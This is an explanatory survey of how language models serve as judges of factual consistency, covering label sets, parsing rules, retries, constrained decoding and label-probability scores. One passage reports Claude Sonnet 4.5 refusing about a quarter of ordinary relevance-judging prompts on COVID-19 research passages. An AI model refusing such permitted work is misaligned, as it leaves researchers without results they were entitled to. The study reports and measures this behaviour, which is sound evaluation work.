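# Language Models as Judges of Factual Consistency: Free Answers, True/False Answers and the "Cannot Decide" Option

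## What a judge of factual consistency does

A judge of factual consistency is a language model that receives a source text and a claim and returns a verdict on whether the source supports the claim. The source may be a news article, a contract or a page from a web search. The claim is usually a sentence that another language model wrote from that source, and such models still add things the source does not contain. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 public test of summaries in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates (rates of unsupported content) of 6.5 to 19.2 percent. There is too much output for people to read, so researchers and companies have a second model check it and treat its verdicts as measurements.

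*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for methods of checking consistency, defines a text as factually consistent with its source if all the factual information in the text agrees with the factual information in the source. The definition excludes opinions and small talk, and it doesn't depend on whether the source is true. Suppose the source is "The clinic opened in March 2019 and treated 400 patients in its first year." The claim that the clinic opened in 2019 is consistent with this source, even if the clinic really opened in 2018. The claim that the clinic opened in Leeds is inconsistent, even if it is true, because the source doesn't mention a town. Honovich and colleagues chose this strict definition because what counts as true in the world depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever decides it, while a fixed source gives every reader the same evidence.

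The same evidence can leave room for doubt about a second claim, "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019." If "first year" in the evidence means the calendar year in which the clinic opened, the claim is true. If it means the first twelve months, the count of 400 runs to the end of February 2020, and the claim is false unless the clinic took on no new patients in January or February. A careful reader may notice that the evidence allows both meanings and answer neither true nor false.

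A judge can depart from the human label by being stricter than the annotators were. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a claim that two named men threw bacon at a mosque and were sentenced to eight months in jail. The human annotators labelled it as supported because the evidence identified the event well enough for them. A judge with 27 billion parameters returned "not enough information" because no passage gave the men's names. This was the more literal reading of its prompt, which had asked for evidence of the whole claim. The judge gave this answer on 59 of the 105 claims that the annotators had called supported, though some of those answers may be plain errors.

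### Source, world and reference answer

Two other tasks resemble this one. The first is judging whether a claim is true in the world. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarizes an experiment in which 15 models had to predict the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 political claims, on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models' answers were compared with the fact-checkers' opinion of each claim, regardless of what any one document contained.

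The other task is grading an answer against a reference answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,000 short factual questions to language models and has another model compare each reply with a stored correct answer. The stored answer takes the place of the source, but the grader must ignore any extra information that does not contradict it. A judge of consistency must count extra information against a reply if the source does not support it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests long answers about a supplied document, treats a whole response as inaccurate if it contains a single ungrounded claim.

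The prompts hardly show these differences. One asks for "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", another for "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT", and a third for yes or no, but the model always reads two texts and writes one of a few permitted words. Findings about how to read off that word may therefore carry over from one task to another, but the judge's accuracy may not. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on several tasks, as writers rather than judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 percent when it had to stay within a given document and 30.7 percent when it had to answer questions from memory. The researchers had picked the memory questions for their difficulty, which accounts for part of the gap. Even so, a judge that relies on its memory instead of the source is doing a different task, and perhaps one it does much worse.

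Grading against a reference can also lead readers to confuse a model that declines to answer with a judge that cannot decide. When a model under test replies "I don't know", the grader of Haas and colleagues gives the label "NOT_ATTEMPTED", which is a firm verdict that the model declined. In their test, Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5 percent of the questions. This figure describes Claude, not the judge, GPT-4.1. Cheng and colleagues also use this label, and add "unknown" for cases where the judge cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree. They found that the extra label improved the grading, but they give no figure for the gain.

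Only "unknown" is an undecided option in the sense that matters here, a permitted label with which the judge gives no true/false verdict. Suppose someone asks a model how many patients the clinic treated in 2019, and it replies that the text does not settle the matter. The model has declined a question, and a judge can confidently call that reply consistent with the source. If the judge itself reads "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019" and returns "cannot decide", the missing verdict is the judge's own. (It may have several meanings, from a gap in the source to a judge that is unsure of its reading.)

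### From the next token to a score

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁). A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt can differ.

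Suppose a prompt about the clinic ends with "Answer (yes or no):" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "No", 0.35 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "The" (invented numbers), with the rest spread over other tokens. Greedy decoding always produces "No". Sampling produces "Yes" in about a third of runs, and in about one in eight it begins a sentence such as "The source does not specify which year" instead of answering yes or no.

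Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as

E ← P_LLM(x ⊕ C)

where x is the item, C is the context (mostly the prompt), ⊕ joins the two, P_LLM is the model's probability function and E is the resulting evaluation. In practice the arrow stands for a chain of separate choices: a label list, a prompt, the output, a readout that turns the output into a label, and a rule that adds up the labels into a score.

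The list of labels comes first, and it may have only two, which leaves no suitable label for a reader who finds the clinic sentence ambiguous. Other lists are longer. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), two judges sorted claims into True, False and Not Enough Information. One of the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tried has four labels: supported, unsupported, contradictory, and one for sentences that need no support, such as greetings.

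The prompt then defines the labels and often specifies which one to use in doubtful cases. A prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs the judge to mark a sentence as not faithful when in doubt. Jacovi and colleagues have the judge label claims it cannot verify as "Inaccurate". The ambiguous clinic claim gets the negative label under either instruction, although nothing in the source contradicts it. Small differences in wording also affect the judge's answers. In the study with synthetic claims, the judge Llama 3.3 tended to call a claim False if it contained any rounded number, until the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor rounding.

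The readout has to turn the model's output into one of the labels. It can search the text for a keyword, but Gu and colleagues point out that the same verdict may appear as "Modification needed.", "Conclusion: Modification needed." or "Yes", and a simple rule will not treat these alike. It can also use the model's probabilities instead of the text. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes a judge that rates the consistency of legal summaries from 1 to 5, with the score taken directly from the next-token distribution, without sampling. Text answers that match no label need a rule of their own. Hobbs and Hinson, for example, counted 13 unreadable answers out of 2,992 as "not supported".

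The last step is to compute a score, which can describe two things. When it rates the model that wrote the texts, the score is the share of those texts that the judge labels consistent. Jacovi and colleagues had three judges label the same 860 responses by GPT-4o. Before any adjustment for evasive replies, the score was 86.7 percent with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, 79.2 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.7 percent with GPT-4o itself. Since the responses were the same, the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest scores comes entirely from the judges and their prompts.

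To rate the judge itself, researchers compare its labels with human labels. Plain accuracy is misleading for many collections because most of their items have the same label. In one version of SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, 90.6 percent of the test items are consistent, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be 90.6 percent accurate. Researchers therefore tend to report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent items and on inconsistent items, which would give that judge 50 percent.

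### From three classes to decision models

The true/false format is older than prompted judges. It comes from natural language inference, also called textual entailment, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that to check consistency, the source is used as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Large collections for fact verification also used three classes. In FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, annotators could label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information to decide.

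Honovich and colleagues merged these classes in 2022. For TRUE, they gathered 11 datasets, from summaries to dialogue, and converted every annotation into consistent or inconsistent. In FEVER and two similar sets, VitaminC and DialFact, "supported" became consistent and both other classes became inconsistent. They did this because most existing data had no finer labels and because a developer who wants to filter out unfaithful text needs a yes-or-no answer. But after the merger, "inconsistent" means only that the source does not establish the claim, so the clinic claim gets the same label whether an annotator finds that the source refutes it or leaves it open.

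A year later Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, used ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) instead of the specialized models. They gave it an article and a summary, defined consistency as full support by the article, and asked for a yes or no answer. In a second version of the prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning first. With reasoning, ChatGPT beat the best earlier methods on three of six datasets. On one of them, CoGenSumm, its balanced accuracy was 74.3 percent with reasoning and 63.3 percent without.

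On five of the six datasets, ChatGPT recognized more than 95 percent of the consistent summaries, but it did poorly at finding the inconsistent ones. For example, it accepted a summary stating that welfare recipients made up a rental company's income, although the article stated that they made up half of it. ChatGPT also didn't always answer yes or no. It sometimes called a summary "partially consistent" or "mostly consistent", and Luo and colleagues counted all of these replies as inconsistent.

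Entailment models and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are no longer current. The main public comparison of judges today is the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, introduced in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Every example in its 11 datasets has a set of source documents, a claim, and a yes/no label for whether the documents support the claim. Small models trained specifically for the task compete there with prompted general models. Since 2026 there has also been a new kind of judge, the decision model, which answers a closed question with probabilities and generates no text. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), TypeSafe introduced the category with its model Jev, and a public catalogue now offers dozens of such models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) explains that a decision model assigns probabilities to labels the user declares in advance, while a general model has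 to generate a token even when researchers limit its answer to one word.

Hobbs and Hinson report that decision models held the top five places among single systems in November 2026, with nimble-v4-max first at an average balanced accuracy of 79.45 percent. Their own system, which combines two decision models with a general frontier model, reached 79.51, a difference well within the margin of error. General models are still competitive. On a sample of about a tenth of the claims, the frontier model alone, asked one plain question per claim, scored 79.63 against 80.00 for the whole system, again too close to separate. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, uses the general model Qwen3.6-Plus as its judge of factual consistency, after a comparison with other general models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

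The newer judges are still somewhat lenient, though less so than those of 2023. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used accepted about 89 percent of the supported claims and caught about 67 percent of the unsupported ones. The frontier model was stricter than either and rejected more of the supported claims than the combined system did.

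## Turning a free answer into a label

A judge may write something else even when the prompt ends with "Answer true or false". The instruction makes "True" and "False" much more likely, but every other token keeps some probability, and for some claims the most likely opening is "The" or "Based". *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) found that judges comparing pairs of texts began with something other than a verdict on up to 49 percent of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt. A free answer that opens this way may still give a verdict later, but the readout then has to find it.

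Some judges give unreadable answers much more often than others. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 judges whether 250 short statements were factually correct, with no source to check them against. The prompts included instructions such as "Answer YES or NO only". Seventeen judges gave a readable answer every time. Qwen3.8-27B had the highest failure rate, with unreadable answers in 11.4 percent of its calls.

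### What judges write instead

Take the ambiguous claim from the previous section, "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019", and a prompt that asks for "true" or "false". These invented replies show the main kinds of off-label output, meaning free answers that match none of the permitted labels:

| Kind of output | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Partial truth | "Partly true. The clinic treated 400 patients, but over its first year." |
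| Hedge | "Probably true." |
| No decision | "This cannot be determined from the source." |
| Refusal | "I can't assess statements about medical treatment." |
| Another label vocabulary | "Unsupported." |
| Two conflicting verdicts | "True. The first year ended in February 2020, so the claim is false." |
| Cut off before the verdict | "The clinic opened in March 2019, so its first year ended in" |

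The strict definition of consistency counts a claim that is only partly supported as inconsistent, so it determines the label for some of these answers. "Probably true" is harder to label because it expresses a degree of belief, and the definition doesn't set a cutoff between the two labels.

A judge can also write both labels without contradicting itself, as in "True if the first year means the calendar year, otherwise false," which is arguably the best answer to the clinic claim. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) put yes/no questions about code, online comments and meals to 12 models and could not parse 7.09 percent of the answers. Most of the failures came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote malformed answers or long conditional ones, so strong models can produce unreadable output too.

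When a model uses labels other than the ones requested, they often come from its training. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, asked 68 models whether a function in a program contained a security flaw. The first line of the answer had to be exactly "Verdict: vulnerable" or "Verdict: not vulnerable". For 27 percent of the functions, VulnLLM-R-7B, a model tuned for security work, wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable", which is the format of its training data.

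A short output limit can cut off the verdict. In the same study, GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3 percent of its samples with a limit of 1,024 tokens, in 0.6 percent with 4,096, and in none with 32,768. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reached the 32,768-token limit in a tenth of its samples, so a limit that is long enough for one judge can be too short for another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge's free-text verdicts failed to parse in about 24 percent of calls.

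### Exact matches and pattern rules

The simplest readout accepts an answer only in the requested form. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, used such a rule on a real consistency task. Three small judges received a claim with a trusted reference and had to say in one word, true or false, whether the claim was fully consistent with the reference. A strict matcher looked for "true" or "false". When an answer had no valid verdict, the researchers sent the same prompt again, and eventually all 3,600 answers in their two main sets were readable. They never interpreted a failure by hand or filled a gap with a guess or the correct label.

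Strict matching rarely finds a verdict where there is none, but it can discard many clear ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare pairs of responses in seven languages. When they asked about one criterion at a time, an average of 74.4 percent of the outputs followed the requested format, while a more tolerant parser found a verdict in 91.7 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two figures were 72.9 and 99.8 percent. A strict rule would have discarded more than a quarter of this judge's answers, almost all of which contained a verdict that simple rules could find.

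Verdicts that a parser misses can change a model's score. Cichoń and Dmitruk showed each model a flawed function and its repaired version, and gave credit only if the model flagged the first and cleared the second. Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold type, and their parser missed the verdict for 14.1 percent of the functions because it couldn't handle asterisks after the colon. A version that ignored the markup missed 0.5 percent. On the same model outputs, this raised the share of correct pairs from 0.083 to 0.114, an increase of more than a third.

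A tolerant rule must specify which verdict counts when the text contains several. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a judge that compares chatbot answers, converts the output to capitals and searches for a label in double brackets, then for one in single brackets. It takes the last match, so a judge that discusses the labels first is scored on its final statement. Cichoń and Dmitruk take the first verdict line after any visible reasoning, because they instruct the model to give its verdict before the explanation. Each rule suits its own prompt, but they disagree on the conflicting reply in the table, where the first match is "true" and the last is "false". Both rules also turn "Partly true" and "Probably true" into "true", and taking the last match labels the conditional answer "false" because it ends with "otherwise false".

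A parser with enough fallback rules can label nearly every answer, but any bias in those rules then enters the data. Temkit tested whether a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation pulls a judge's next verdict in the same direction. The parser checks the opening word for yes or no, then applies patterns to the first sentence, and finally counts keywords, weighted by their position. An earlier version had patterns that favoured "no" and missed some "yes" answers, which inflated the number of "no" answers in the baseline and hid part of the effect. With symmetric rules, the estimate on the same responses rose from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

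#### When "INCORRECT" counts as "CORRECT"

A much cruder mistake came up in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), which studied whether small models give up correct answers to trivia questions when a user objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers with one of four labels: CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. The parser first checked the grader's output for the string "CORRECT". Since "INCORRECT" also contains that string, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT.

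The first graded run produced 190 CORRECT labels, 10 RETRACTED, and no INCORRECT or UNCLEAR. By these labels, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters had an initial accuracy of 100 percent. Aamir and Bin Adil knew both results were impossible because they had read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer. They changed the parser to match whole words and look for INCORRECT first. Because they had stored the transcripts, they only had to repeat the grading.

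The usual labels for consistency are prone to the same error. "Inconsistent" contains "consistent", "unsupported" contains "supported" and "untrue" contains "true", and each mistake favours the text under test. Matching whole words fixes these three but not "not supported" or "not true", where the positive word stands on its own, so the parser has to look for the negated form first. Aamir and Bin Adil were lucky that their bug was so complete. If it had affected one verdict in thirty, the counts would have looked plausible, and someone would probably have found the error only by comparing a sample of raw outputs with their labels.

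Their study compared a language-model grader with a common shortcut that counts a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer. When the reference answer is "Mars", the shortcut treats "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as the model keeping its answer, although the model gave it up. The shortcut understated how often the two models gave in by about 18 and 24 percentage points relative to the language-model grader.

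An output can also parse and still get the wrong label. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) had 36 models answer questions from 15 collections and end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. Pattern rules then extracted the answer and compared it with a reference. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B broke the format more than 60 percent of the time. The rules understated its accuracy by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because of parsing failures. Qwen-3 32B almost always kept to the format on multiple-choice questions, but the rules still understated its accuracy by 23.8 points, nearly all because the extracted text didn't match the reference exactly. The model fell about 18 places in the ranking.

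These models were answering questions rather than judging texts. The losses should be smaller for a judge, since a true/false label is easier to match than a formula. But a low rate of parsing failures doesn't prove that a judge's labels are right either.

### A second model as extractor

Researchers can use another model to label the judge's whole answer instead of writing more patterns. A model can handle bold type, paraphrases and unfamiliar labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small model (210 million parameters) to check whether an answer matches the reference. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, its output matched their correctness labels for 98.5 percent of answers, compared with 88.1 percent for the pattern rules.

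Cichoń and Dmitruk made the most direct comparison of the two approaches. They gave three extractor models, Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, every analysis that the 68 tested models had written about the main set of functions. They told the extractors to report only what the analysis concluded and not to assess the code. Where an analysis had a verdict line, the extractors agreed with it on a median of 99.9, 96.8 and 99.9 percent of samples per model, respectively. Using an extractor instead of the verdict line made almost no difference for the typical model, with a median change of 0.001 in the share of correct pairs.

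The differences were large where the analysis and the verdict line conflicted. One model, a version of gpt-oss-20b altered to remove its tendency to refuse, wrote "vulnerable" for both functions in 99 percent of pairs, regardless of its analysis. The extractors agreed with its verdict lines on only 63 to 66 percent of samples, and its share of correct pairs was 0.006 with the parser but 0.16 to 0.18 with the extractors. The parser's figure applies to a program that acts on the verdict line, while a person who reads the analysis might get a result closer to the extractors' figure.

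Extractors can also be biased. The gpt-oss-120b extractor lowered GPT-5.2's share of correct pairs from 0.111 to 0.064 and the Qwen3.6 models' shares by 0.06 to 0.11, while the other two extractors lowered the Qwen models' shares by at most 0.03. In nearly all of its disagreements with the parser, the verdict line was "not vulnerable" but the extractor interpreted the analysis as "vulnerable". A biased extractor therefore distorts a score much as Temkit's first parser did, but nobody can find the fault by reading its rules.

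The extractors did worst when there was no verdict to extract. Each one received about 5,200 samples without a verdict line and still returned a verdict for all but 0.2 to 0.3 percent of them. In a smaller test with commercial models as extractors, Grok 4.3 answered "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. The instructions had asked for a data field containing either true or false, with no value for a missing verdict. Under such instructions, an extractor that received the reply "This cannot be determined from the source" would have to act as a second judge and choose a verdict that the first judge never gave. A third value such as "no verdict" would at least let it report that the verdict was missing.

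An extractor is still the best option when a model answers in its own format. For VulnLLM-R-7B, which uses its own labels, the share of correct pairs was 0.07 with the parser and 0.12 with the extractors. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend requiring a verdict line, reading it with a fixed parser, and reporting how often an extractor disagrees with it. The parser keeps the main score reproducible, and the disagreement rate reveals models whose text contradicts their verdict.

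### Asking the judge again

A retry takes little compute and can completely fix some failures. If the output limit cut the answer off, a second call with a higher limit will often produce the verdict. Retrying without any changes achieves little if the judge uses greedy decoding, because the same prompt will usually produce the same text.

With sampling, retrying until the judge gives a verdict changes what the researchers measure. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the judge started its answer with "No" in 45 percent of runs, "Yes" in 35 percent and something else in 20 percent. If none of those other openings leads to a verdict and the researchers repeat the call until they get one, they will record "No" in 0.45/0.80 = 56 percent of cases and "Yes" in 44 percent. The record then omits the other 20 percent, even though those answers may have signaled that the source is ambiguous.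 Zhou and Lin's clean set of 3,600 answers therefore can't show how often their judges would have answered with something other than the two labels without retries. Keeping the first output and the number of retries preserves this information.

The policy should also be the same for every judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* treated unreadable outputs from GPT-4.1 as missing, without repeating the calls. But it re-ran 14 prompts for Claude several days later, and its program for Gemini put failed prompts back in the queue when the program resumed. The paper discloses this, and the numbers are small, but in a closer comparison a judge with several attempts would have an advantage over a judge with one.

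### Refusals and malformed answers

Some outputs still have no label after these steps. Bellibatlu and colleagues sort every call into one of three outcomes. A verdict is a response that their strict parser can map to a permitted label. A refusal is a response that the model's provider marks as declined, usually with no text. A malformed response is one that the judge completed but the parser could not map. They store its raw text and never assign it the nearest label.

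They test whether a judge gives the same verdict when the question is worded differently. A malformed response reflects a judgment that the parser could not read, and guessing its label could create an agreement that the judge never showed, so they count it as a disagreement between the two wordings. They leave refusals out of the comparison because the provider stopped the response before the judge had decided anything. They argue that counting "refused" as a third label would be worse, since a judge that refused everything would then look perfectly stable.

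Separating refusals from malformed responses made a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, the judges had to pick the more relevant of two passages from COVID-19 research. Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed responses. Counting the refusals as malformed would have raised its format error rate to 41.7 percent, compared with 22.4 percent among the calls it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent of the same prompts and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, so the medical subject alone can't explain Sonnet's refusals.

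The share of Sonnet's responses that were malformed also varied with the wording of the question, from 32.7 percent under one set of wordings to 12.2 percent under the other. A researcher who compared only the readable verdicts across the two sets would be comparing different selections of items.

### Counting the outputs that remain

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims and the readout finds 820 "true", 120 "false" and 60 outputs that it cannot map. The inconsistency rate, the share of claims that count as false, then depends on what happens to the 60:

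| Policy for the 60 outputs | Calculation | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 120 / 940 | 12.8% |
| Count them as false | 180 / 1,000 | 18.0% |
| Count them as true | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |

The judge wrote the same text in all three cases, yet the six-point gap can easily change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model wrote another 1,000 claims, and the judge gave a readable verdict on every one, calling 140 of them "false". The second model's rate is then 14.0 percent, which looks worse than the first model's rate if the researchers drop the 60 outputs and better if they count them as false.

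Dropping may seem neutral because it assigns no label to anyone. In fact it assumes that the 60 claims contain the same share of inconsistent ones as the other 940, which would be about 8. Let π be the true share of inconsistent claims, u₁ the share of inconsistent claims that end in an unmappable output, and u₀ the same share for consistent claims. If the readable verdicts are all correct, the rate after dropping is

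π(1 − u₁) / [π(1 − u₁) + (1 − π)(1 − u₀)]

For any π between 0 and 1, this equals π only if u₁ = u₀, meaning failures are unrelated to the true label. Server errors or random interruptions could meet this condition. Hedges and partial truths probably don't, because something in the claim prompts them. If 40 of the 60 claims are inconsistent and 20 are consistent, the true rate is 160 in 1,000, or 16.0 percent, and dropping the 60 claims understates it by more than three points. The judge would have failed to give a usable answer on a quarter of the inconsistent claims but only 2.4 percent of the consistent ones.

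If human labels exist for a sample of the claims, researchers can estimate u₁ and u₀ directly. Without labels, they can still sort the 60 outputs by kind before choosing a policy. If 25 are partial truths, the strict definition of consistency makes those claims false, which leaves 35 outputs in doubt. This narrows the range of possible rates from 12.0–18.0 percent to 14.5–18.0 percent.

Published studies handle missing or unreadable verdicts in different ways. Mikhailov and colleagues count each one as an error by the judge. This is sensible for choosing a judge, since a user can't use an unreadable answer, but it doesn't distinguish poor judgment from poor formatting. *Behind Aggregate Scores* drops unreadable outputs. Its judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, so one invalid output removes the prompt from every comparison that involves that condition.

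Reporting a range avoids having to choose how to count unreadable answers. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often safety judges change their verdict after a rewrite. For one judge, Gemini-Flash, 153 of 735 comparisons had no readable answer after the rewrite. The study reports a lower figure that leaves out these failures and an upper figure that counts each one as a changed verdict. Leaving out failures gives a figure slightly above the true minimum. In the example with 1,000 claims, it gives 12.8 percent, while the lowest possible rate is 12.0 percent. Getting the full range requires counting all the failures one way, then all of them the other way.

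Such a range can be wide even when few answers are unreadable. In Temkit's results, 7.09 percent of the responses were missing, and the main effect of 0.17 standard deviations could shrink to 0.025 or grow to 0.32, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Temkit considers these extremes unlikely, because all the missing answers would have to lean the same way. The treatment of unreadable answers can matter less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a judge's total error rate changed by at most 0.061 depending on whether unparsed ratings were counted as positive, counted as negative or dropped. For a simple rate, the range is as wide as the share of unmappable outputs. The label Hobbs and Hinson chose for their few unreadable answers hardly mattered, because those answers could move such a rate by less than half a point.

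## Restricting the judge to true or false

Researchers can avoid unreadable answers, and most parsing rules and retries, by restricting the judge to the permitted labels. But the judge then labels a claim even when it would otherwise have written "Partly true" or "This cannot be determined from the source", and that label looks the same as one it would have chosen freely.

### Schemas, masks and label probabilities

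One method is to send the model a schema, a machine-readable description of the required output. For the claim "The clinic treated 400 patients in 2019", the schema could require a field named "verdict" whose value must be "true" or "false". OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the company's software enforces a schema. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. After each token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the others by setting their probability to zero. The model picks from the tokens that remain, so when it reaches the value of "verdict", it can only write "true" or "false".

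Training alone was not reliable enough. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 scored 93 percent on the company's test of schemas after special training, and 100 percent when the mask was added. A request can still come back without a label if the model refuses for safety reasons or the output reaches its length limit before it is complete. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured outputs*, also lists these two cases.

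Researchers who run a model on their own computers can apply a mask at the position of the verdict, without a schema. They can also skip generation and compare the probabilities of the labels. *FActScore* (2023), which splits a text into short factual statements and checks each one against a knowledge source, does the latter. Its prompt contains retrieved passages, the statement and the question "True or False?", and the method picks the label with the higher probability. For commercial models that didn't reveal their probabilities, it searched the generated text for the two words instead. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the tool for open models. It can also compare probabilities, but all the paper's experiments parsed the generated text. Results from the same family of tools can therefore differ in how the verdict was obtained.

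Comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" takes little compute because the model processes the prompt once and generates no text. If each label is a single token, this method and greedy decoding with all other tokens masked both select the more likely label. When some other token is more likely than both labels, the result is forced, because greedy decoding without the mask would have chosen that token instead.

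### How 3 percent becomes "67% true"

To turn the two probabilities into a score, researchers usually renormalise them, which means dividing by their sum:

s = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Suppose the judge gives "True" a probability of 0.02 and "False" 0.01, with the remaining 0.97 going to other tokens such as "The" and "Based". Renormalising over the two options gives a score of 0.02/0.03, which a program would report as "67% true". A second claim, with 0.60 for "True" and 0.30 for "False", gets the same score. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't reflect their sum, the option mass, which is 0.03 for the first claim and 0.90 for the second.

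For the claim with the low option mass, the score may even favor the opposite of the verdict the judge would usually reach in a free answer. In 97 percent of free answers, the judge would start with something other than a label. Suppose 30 percent of those answers conclude that the claim is true and 70 percent that it is false. The share of "true" verdicts is then 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.30, or 31 percent, although the forced read returns "true".

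If every answer that opens with "true" or "false" keeps that verdict, the share of free answers that end in "true" must lie between p(True) and 1 − p(False). This range is 2 to 99 percent for one claim and 60 to 70 percent for the other. Its width is one minus the option mass, p(True) + p(False).

A cutoff of 0.5 may not suit a renormalised score either. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a program compared a model's probabilities for "YES" and "NO" and took an action if the score was at least 0.5. With a Llama model, all the test scores fell between 0.119 and 0.321, so the program never acted, though the scores may still have ranked the cases usefully.

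### Finding the label's probability

Labels of more than one token complicate the calculation. Suppose the labels are "supported" and "not supported", and the judge gives "supported" a probability of 0.02 and "not" 0.01 as the first token. After "not", it gives "supported" only 0.3, because it might also write "stated" or "clear". The label "not supported" therefore has a probability of 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, and comparing whole labels gives "supported" a score of 0.02/0.023, or 87 percent. But a mask renormalises the probabilities at every position. After "not", it raises the probability of "supported" to 1, so the score for the label "supported" becomes 0.02/0.03, or 67 percent. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) avoids this distortion by running the finished answer through the model a second time without the mask.

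Comparing only the probabilities of first tokens fails if two labels start with the same token. "Not supported" and "not enough information" both start with "not", so the probability of "not" doesn't show which label the model favors.

The same label can also appear as several tokens, such as "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a model that flags risky content, adds up the probabilities of all such variants among the most likely tokens. It counts any token that contains "yes" or "no", regardless of case. As described, this rule would also count "Not" and "Now" as "no", the same kind of mistake as reading "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT".

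With a hosted model, researchers may see only a few of the most likely tokens. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) uses the top five at each position. The researcher must first find the position of the label, since an answer such as "Score 4*" begins with a word that doesn't show which score was given. In the paper's example, three of the four possible scores are among the top five tokens at that position, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The fourth score counts as zero because it is outside the top five.

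If the judge writes out its reasoning before the label, the label's probability contains almost no information about how close the decision was. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of fact-checking judges with four labels, examined 279 such verdicts from gpt-oss-120b. The median probability of the chosen label was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. The reasoning already contained the verdict, and the label only copied it, so the probability is also a poor basis for withholding a verdict. The researchers had first asked for a single letter without reasoning. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were then punctuation marks and word fragments, and each of the other three letters had a probability below one in ten billion.

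### Early evidence from multiple-choice tests

In 2024, the most common way to score a language model on a multiple-choice test was to take its likeliest option letter at the first token as its answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these first-token answers with the written answers of six models. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B and in as few as 13.3 percent for the 70B version. In many of the mismatches, the written answer was a refusal. On MMLU, a knowledge test, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0 percent by its written answers and 34.9 percent by its first tokens.

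The study also showed that a prompt can easily shift the first token. One version of the prompt included a dummy question with the line "Answer: C" to illustrate the format. With this version, the first-token readout selected C for about 85 percent of Llama 2 70B's answers, compared with 32 percent when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread much more evenly.

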